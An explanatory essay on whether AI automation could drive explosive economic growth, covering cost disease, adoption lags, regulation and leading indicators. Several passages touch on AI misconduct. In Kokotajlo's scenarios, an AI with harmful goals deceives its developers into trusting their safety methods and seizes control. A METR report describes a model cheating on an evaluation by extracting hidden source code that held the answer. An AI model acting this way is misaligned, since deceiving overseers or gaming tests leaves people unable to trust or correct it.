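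Binder thinks that AI able to do all remote work could also control robots. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. He infers that robots lack competent control, not hardware. His examples show that machines can do some very skilled manual work, but a few essential tasks could still remain hard to automate for years.

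### Services that stay human

Some work may stay with humans because customers want it to. People still pay to watch chess tournaments between humans, though computers play better. Some may also prefer a human teacher or therapist.

Services that machines can't make more productive become relatively more expensive as machines get better at everything else, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A babysitter can look after only a few children at once, but babysitters' wages rise with everyone else's as factories make the economy richer. Spending therefore shifts towards babysitting, and manufacturing makes up less of measured output.

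The equation with an elasticity of 0.5 shows how this could happen. Suppose human services start at 5% of spending and their output never grows, while the output of everything else doubles every year.

| Year | Machine-made output | Total output | Growth over the year | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 83% | 17% |
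| 3 | 8 | 5.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 9.1 | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 37% | 63% |
| 6 | 64 | 15.4 | 23% | 77% |
| 7 | 128 | 17.4 | 13% | 87% |

Total growth stays above 30% for five years and then falls quickly, even though machine-made output keeps doubling. Cost disease therefore ends the explosive growth in measured output, but only after more than three doublings.

How far output can grow depends heavily on the starting share of tasks for which people insist on human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this share would be 5–10% of today's tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, they estimate that output could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Their pessimistic case has a human share of 25% and an elasticity of one third, which allows only 8-fold growth. That would still be explosive on average if it took less than eight years. The 8-fold figure assumes that everyone can move into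 the human services, and output can only double if nobody does.

Computers provide some evidence for the economists' side. survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), an unsigned write-up of a talk by Jones, reports that payments for computers peaked at just under 4.5% of American output in 2000 and have since fallen to about 3%. Computers became far more plentiful over that time, but their prices fell faster than their numbers grew.

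Binder agrees that human services will become expensive but denies that this would slow the production of machines. Part of this disagreement about the effects of automation disappears once both sides say what they are measuring. An estimate of physical output should set f to the human share of work in the supply chain for steel, chips and robots, however much people spend on human services.

### How slowly new technologies spread

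Firms may take decades to use AI well, even if it can do nearly everything. According to survival8, factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors had to reorganise their buildings, which took decades, because each machine could now have its own motor instead of drawing power from a central shaft. Self-driving cars have also spread slowly. No team completed the American government's first competition for them in 2004, and Stanford won the second in 2005, but two decades later they were still rare in most places. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly, but still expects a modest effect on total growth for at least a decade or two.

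Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human mental work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he thinks a few more years matter little. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because they could learn a job without the firm redesigning it. People have already adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

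His reply works only if a fully automated sector can expand by itself. Such a sector needs only some initial investment and doesn't depend on every other firm adopting AI. Even a very large cut in that investment would delay the first doubling by only a few years. But if growth depends on existing firms replacing workers one task at a time, slow adoption can prevent explosive growth, because it spreads the same gain over more years.

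Slow adoption could still end in very fast growth. Suppose workers can move freely, tasks come in fixed proportions and machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year. Output takes 50 years to first double, but it grows by 25% in the year when the human share of tasks falls from 5% to 4%, and by 100% in the year when it falls from 2% to 1%. Output triples in the four years before that one-year doubling, so this path would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that automating the last tasks removes the bottlenecks that limited the value of all the earlier automation.

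The dispute over the speed of adoption is mainly about when full automation happens. Past technologies are a fair guide to how long firms take to reorganise, but a weaker guide to growth after full automation. Electricity and computers made workers more productive but did not let anyone manufacture more workers.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three arguments for explosive growth. In the one they treat as strongest, an economy able to build its own workers could also put more of them into research. They use an estimate of how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. On that estimate, growth would keep accelerating if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by just over 60% before counting any new ideas.

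They also rely on their calculation that cheap AI workers could push growth above 30% a year even if technology did not improve. They are less confident in the argument from a one-off gain. If machines did 90% of tasks at almost no cost, the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5 and all resources could move to the remaining tasks, output would rise 100-fold. That assumes practically unlimited machine work, but if AI only increased the input to each task tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, far fewer than the billions of people who work.

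They also consider nine objections to these arguments. They judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth, using verbal labels for the probability ranges in the table.

| Objection | Probability that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks too gradually | 10–33% |
| AI systems don't reliably do what people intend | 10–33% |
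| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits stop growth early | 1–10% |

The initial estimate for land, energy and capital was higher. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era, and then slowing population growth became a new limit. Assuming one new limit per 30-fold speed-up, there is a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu lowered this estimate after looking at particular inputs. For example, cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, which leaves room for six doublings.

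Gradual automation would prevent explosive growth only if it were very slow. A 10,000-fold increase over 80 years would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could take at most 30 to 40 years to go from having a noticeable economic effect to full automation. The same increase over 35 years would average 30% a year, which is the threshold for explosive growth, so growth in their slowest case would be close to the threshold.

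Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as a task that machines can't do, because people would have to supervise the systems or make important decisions themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu say this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if 25% of tasks stayed human and the elasticity was one third. They use the same numbers for people's preference for human services, but conclude that growth could still be explosive if automation took less than a decade. Both conclusions are possible because the outcome depends on how quickly the 8-fold increase happens.

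If the nine objections were independent, these ranges would imply only a 9% to 57% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because if large numbers of very capable AI systems can get around one bottleneck, they can probably get around others. Given AI that can do most or all work, they therefore consider explosive growth "about as likely as not", which they define as 33–66%. They call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

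Their judgement about individual bottlenecks seems more useful than the overall probability, because the ranges are wide and the theory comes from economies where people do most of the work. They admit this and advise against high confidence in either direction.

### Regulation and competition between countries

Governments could also choose to prevent rapid growth, for example by restricting the largest AI training runs, limiting the data companies may use, or banning AI from work such as medicine and law. A ban on AI in some jobs leaves a share of tasks to people, so the twenty-task example applies. If the law reserves 5% of work for people, output can still grow 20-fold as long as anyone may do that work, but growth could stop much sooner if the work requires a licence that few people can get.

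Binder doubts that restrictions would last. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and there would always be a temptation to break the agreement.

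Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree. They expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power. As software improves and chips get cheaper, training a given AI system takes less money and equipment, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself between the 1780s and the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

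The English example is weak evidence that an agreement among many countries would fail. England wanted to profit from its machines while denying them to others, so everyone else had a reason to break the rules. Countries that feared the technology itself would have a reason to keep it out. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems became dangerous to whoever used them, companies and governments would hold back in their own interest, even without a global agreement. They also think that large, visible failures could frighten people into acting, and that the first systems able to replace workers will need so much computing power that governments could find and regulate them. As Yudkowsky observed, countries already give up a good deal of growth by restricting immigration and house building, even though their rivals could gain by allowing more.

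A country that broke an agreement would also need time to pull ahead. It would first have to build its machine industries. If it then started with 1% of world output and doubled every 1.2 years, it would need eight years to match the rest of the world. In that time, other countries could copy it or refuse to sell it chips, minerals and machine tools. Binder expects countries to automate anyway because of the profits. That seems likely if the main harm from automation is lost jobs, but much less likely if governments come to see another country's automated industry as a threat to their survival.

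## Comparing output doublings with other signs of disruption

Output may react to automation too late to serve as a warning. Governments that want to regulate AI, or to keep up with a rival that uses it, would probably have to decide before output had doubled once. Other measures should change earlier, but most describe AI or people's expectations about it, and can rise for years while factories produce little more than before.

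### Could decisive events come before faster growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) argues that output is a poor guide to the dangers of AI. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce those dangers. Better AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different abilities and take different lengths of time to happen once AI has them. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but accepts that it could come years after growth speeds up.

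One reason is cost. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run could still be worth using as a political faction's secret strategist, but to speed up the whole economy, AI systems would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people. Companies would also have to design products and build factories, and politics and war can move faster than that. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years.

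An AI system with harmful goals might not need to seize power. If it persuaded its developers that their safety methods had worked, its main opponents would stop resisting it and it would have more time. Kokotajlo also describes superpowers that hoard their best AI instead of selling its services, and persuasion tools that leave people unable to agree on what is true. In both cases, the important change would happen while output grew normally.

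New technology can even lower measured output at first. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook *The Economics of Growth* explains that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly restructuring. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning the factory, it sells less that year, and the statistics may not count the redesign as investment. Regulation could also stop very capable AI from raising output. Yudkowsky raised this possibility, and *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses it.

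Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which Christiano's test would mislead. In one, weaker AI systems have been profitable for years and everyone is alarmed about AI, but companies are so slow to deploy them that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%. This counts as fast under the test, even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government uses most of its country's computing power to build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, and people lose control almost at once. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the change counts as slow.

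He would rather define a slow takeoff by features that make it safer or easier to notice, such as small failures coming before catastrophic ones and many groups having advanced AI. This definition is closer to what he cares about, but forecasters can't measure those features nearly as precisely as output.

### The replies

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano expects this because he thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy one system widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. He also considers growth a good indicator of other effects, including military advantage.

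In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo points out that European powers controlled the world's oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, although world output did not grow really fast until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries and by 0.76% a year from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have risen about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

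The commenter then shortened the periods to fit a modern economy. American output might double in 15 years, then again in seven, and observers might not recognise a new era until the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo conceded that the colonial example supports his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first.

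The old population figures are uncertain, but the reply seems right that the leading economies gave some warning. Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on this example, only on the possibility that taking control is easier or quicker than rebuilding the world's industry, which nobody has ruled out. Output is still the right measure of how much cheap automated labour has changed the economy, but people who want to know when to act should also follow measures that change sooner.

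### Why a fast-growing sector barely affects output

A small sector can triple every year without much effect on the total. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of output and triples every year, doubling about every seven and a half months, while everything else grows by 3% a year.

| Year | AI's share of output | Growth of total output over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
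| 3 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |

In the first year, AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth, because the part of the economy growing by 200% is only 0.1% of output. An economist could easily mistake the first three years for an ordinary upswing, but three years later growth is explosive. Starting with a share of 1% instead of 0.1% would make all of this happen about two years earlier.

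The American AI sector already accounts for more than 0.1% of American output. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, treat all data centres and AI laboratories as if they stood on an island, and calculate what the island produces minus the electricity and labour it brings in. By this measure, AI produced $42 billion of output in 2023, $102 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025, the last of which is the $250 billion estimate that Import AI quoted. The 2025 figure is about 0.8% of American output, and the increase during that year was worth about half a percentage point of growth.

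If the sector kept growing by 145% a year and the rest of the economy by 3%, American growth would pass 9% in 2028. That assumes AI adds to other output without replacing any of it, and that customers find uses for more than twice as much AI each year as the year before.

The calculation also depends on prices. If the quantity of AI tripled each year while its price fell by two-thirds, its share of spending would stay at 0.1%. AI would then add a constant 0.2 percentage points to growth each year. Computer chips followed roughly this pattern.

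Korinek and McKelvey explain why growth in AI could begin to add much more to measured output. At present, each new AI system competes mainly with older ones, so the price of a given ability collapses. Once AI can replace workers in much of the economy, buyers would compare its price with workers' wages. The price might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in the quantity of AI would start to count almost fully towards output. Growth statistics could therefore change abruptly even if the pace of technical progress did not.

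Most AI output is also an intermediate good, which one firm buys from another and uses up. It raises GDP only if the buyer produces more or better final goods. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvements had passed into final goods, they would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They don't claim that this happened, because a higher score on a test may be worth little to the customer.

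Even millions of AI workers would have a limited effect on output at first. Windows on Theory calculates that, without more machines and buildings, adding 10 million of them to an American labour force of 160 million would raise output by about 4%, and adding 50 million would raise it by about 18%.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons should rise well before output does, because companies can't use an ability that no system has yet.

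The time horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase each year. METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse at tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

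The horizon can overstate what AI does at work, because most of the original tasks involved software and had answers that a computer could check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole. The measurements are also fragile. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

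OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but even by its own estimates, agents still failed more than half the time on these tasks, which would take a person less than a day.

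*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from company data that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's abilities in real research. Naam, its author, reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had extrapolated. He is persuasive about AI's current abilities, but progress was fast at lower reliability. In October, agents succeeded more often on four- to eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at March's success rate more than doubled in seven months. The slower progress at high reliability probably matters more for automation, since a firm can't remove its workers from a process that fails half the time.

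### Capability indices and the speed of AI research

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. The index has lately risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

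An index like this has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80. It can show whether progress is speeding up, but only over long periods. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points below the October figure. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about seven weeks of progress.

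The index also covers only the models that Epoch can test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal information to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the blogger Zvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Zvi adds that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

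If METR is right, this is one of the most important early signs, because AI research that speeds itself up could shorten every later stage. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Faster AI research would also do little at first to shorten the delays in building mines, power plants and factories.

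### Revenue, computing and electricity

AI companies' revenue depends on what customers will pay for, so companies can't raise it just by training a model to pass tests. It should rise before total output does, because a sector can grow many times over before it is large enough to affect the economy. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI services earned $28 billion in 2023, $68 billion in 2024 and $164 billion in 2025, a 142% increase over 2024.

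Korinek and McKelvey modelled these figures by estimating how much computing AI companies use to serve customers and multiplying its cost by 1.5, which assumes that revenue grows exactly as fast as that cost. Even audited revenue could mislead in both directions. It excludes the value of free services, and falling prices hide growth in what customers get. On the other hand, some customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money and may stop spending if the investors lose interest.

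Spending on computing should move earlier still, because developers must train a system before anyone can buy its services. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing used for AI in the United States would have cost $219 billion to rent in 2025, up from $90 billion a year earlier. The physical amount of computing grew by 214%, doubling in about seven months. Data centres are built before they are used, so their construction reveals even more about expectations, but those expectations can be wrong, as when investors built too many railways and telephone cables. Construction also adds to GDP immediately, so a building boom can raise growth before AI has replaced any workers.

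Electricity use is harder to misreport. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI data centres in the United States used about $12 billion of electricity in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. At around 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would be 3–4% of American electricity use, which is several times AI's share of output. Continued growth should therefore affect national electricity use before it affects GDP. Electricity use understates growth in computing because new chips do more with each kilowatt-hour, and it includes waste as well as useful work.

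Total electricity use is a better sign of industrial expansion than AI's share of it. In Binder's central path, electricity output takes four or five years to double, which means growth of about 15–19% a year. An economy that only builds data centres could briefly increase its electricity use, but sustained growth would require factories, steel mills and mines.

### Robots, firms and jobs

The number of robots should multiply some years before physical output does, because robots have to exist before they can build anything. The number of humanoid robots installed in factories, and the hours they work, would be more informative than the number made, since universities and research institutes buy most humanoids. Robotic arms are much more common in industry, but they mostly repeat one task, so even a large rise in installations could reflect ordinary mechanisation.

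Surveys of firms' adoption of AI usually measure the share of firms that use it at all, so a firm where one employee uses a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated half its work. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it must stop growing once every firm uses AI, which is when growth in use within firms could matter most. Measuring AI spending per worker or hours of machine work avoids both problems.

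OpenAI shows how far adoption can go in a firm unusually well suited to it. In October 2026, its median researcher used about $2,400 of agents' work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000, as much as a very good salary. For each day of a researcher's work, the agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days, up from 0.5, according to iXBT's article.

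That does not make one researcher as productive as six or seven. OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is only the opinion of people who like their tools, but it is a more plausible estimate of the gain than the number of hours agents run.

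Employment could fall before or after output accelerates. Companies can stop hiring for jobs that AI does well long before robots are common, and young workers would probably notice first. But employers also stop hiring in recessions, so the useful comparison is between workers whose jobs AI can do and similar workers whose jobs it can't. Employment might even rise while an automated industry is being built, because people would still have to staff the factories that make the first machines.

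Labour's share of income has a similar weakness. The share should eventually fall if machines can replace people in all work. But cost disease can shift spending towards services that still need people, so a stable or rising share would not prove that automation had stalled. The share still matters to governments, because they raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages.

### What interest rates reveal about expectations

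Financial markets might react years before output does. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years, whether it turns out well or badly. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in the future have less reason to save now. If enough people believed such AI was coming, they would borrow more and lend less, which would raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation).

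The standard formula is the one Binder uses for consumption, solved for the rate of return:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. As before, ρ is the discount rate and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value. With ρ at 0.01 and η at 1.35, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3.7%, and growth of 30% a year gives about 36%.

Actual investors would be uncertain, and this makes the signal much weaker than it first appears. Suppose there is some chance that consumption grows by 2% a year for 20 years and then by 30% a year for ten. Otherwise it grows by 2% throughout. In the formula, the interest rate on a 30-year bond with no risk of default would be:

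| Probability of explosive growth after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 14.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate on a 30-year bond by only about a third of a percentage point. The bond's price depends mainly on the ordinary future, because that is where its owner would still need the money. A 10% chance that everyone dies within the 30 years has almost the same effect. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within a few decades, but not that they consider it impossible.

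Investors may also not behave as the formula assumes. People who expect to lose their wages to machines might save more to own some of the machines. Someone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but will profit in time to enjoy the money only if other investors change their minds fairly soon. Government borrowing and ageing populations also affect interest rates. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI investment to raise the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, but they think conventional statistics will show this weakly and late.

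In the discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo agreed that the share prices of AI companies are a significantly better measure than world output, though still not a great one. Share prices can rise because investors expect profits many years away, or because of a bubble. They can also stay low during a real transformation if competition or taxes leave the companies with little profit.

### Which readings would show that the transition had begun?

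The table shows the most informative readings alongside the growth of world output. The dollar figures are Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States.

| Measure | Latest reading | Recent pace | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | – | About 3% a year | – |
| METR's time horizon | Still rising in November 2026 | Doubling about every 4 months | Well before output |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Just above 166 in October 2026 | About 14 points a year | Well before output |
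| Success on OpenAI's 2–4 hour research tasks | 46% in October 2026 | Doubled in 7 months | Before output |
| AI services revenue | $164 billion in 2025 | 142% a year | Before output |
| Value of AI computing | $219 billion in 2025 | 142% a year | Before output |
| Electricity for AI | $12 billion in 2025 | 102% a year | Somewhat before output |
| Robotic arms produced | About 570,000 in 2025 | Doubling every 8 years | Before physical output |

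AI is growing very fast, while the industrial measures look ordinary. One would expect this pattern in the first years of the small-sector example, but also if AI became a large software industry without ever being able to run factories. These measures can't yet distinguish the two cases.

Four changes together would be strong evidence that a transition to automated production had begun:

1. AI revenue keeps at least doubling each year after it passes about 2% of output, and the price of a given ability stops collapsing because AI now competes with wages.
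2. Factories, not laboratories, buy most new general-purpose robots. The number at work at least doubles every year, and they run for most of the day with little supervision.
3. Makers of machine tools, power equipment and basic metals grow several times faster than the rest of the economy, and total electricity use grows by more than 10% a year.
4. Investment takes a rising share of output, and long-term real interest rates go up by several percentage points without a government debt crisis to explain it.

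The third change would be the most telling, because an economy can't copy its factories without first making many more machines. World output might still be growing by only 4% or 5% a year at that stage. A single year of 6% growth would be weak evidence, since the world economy grew by about that much in 2021 while recovering from the pandemic. Two such years in a row without a preceding recession would be much harder to explain any other way, but machine makers' orders should already have risen by then.
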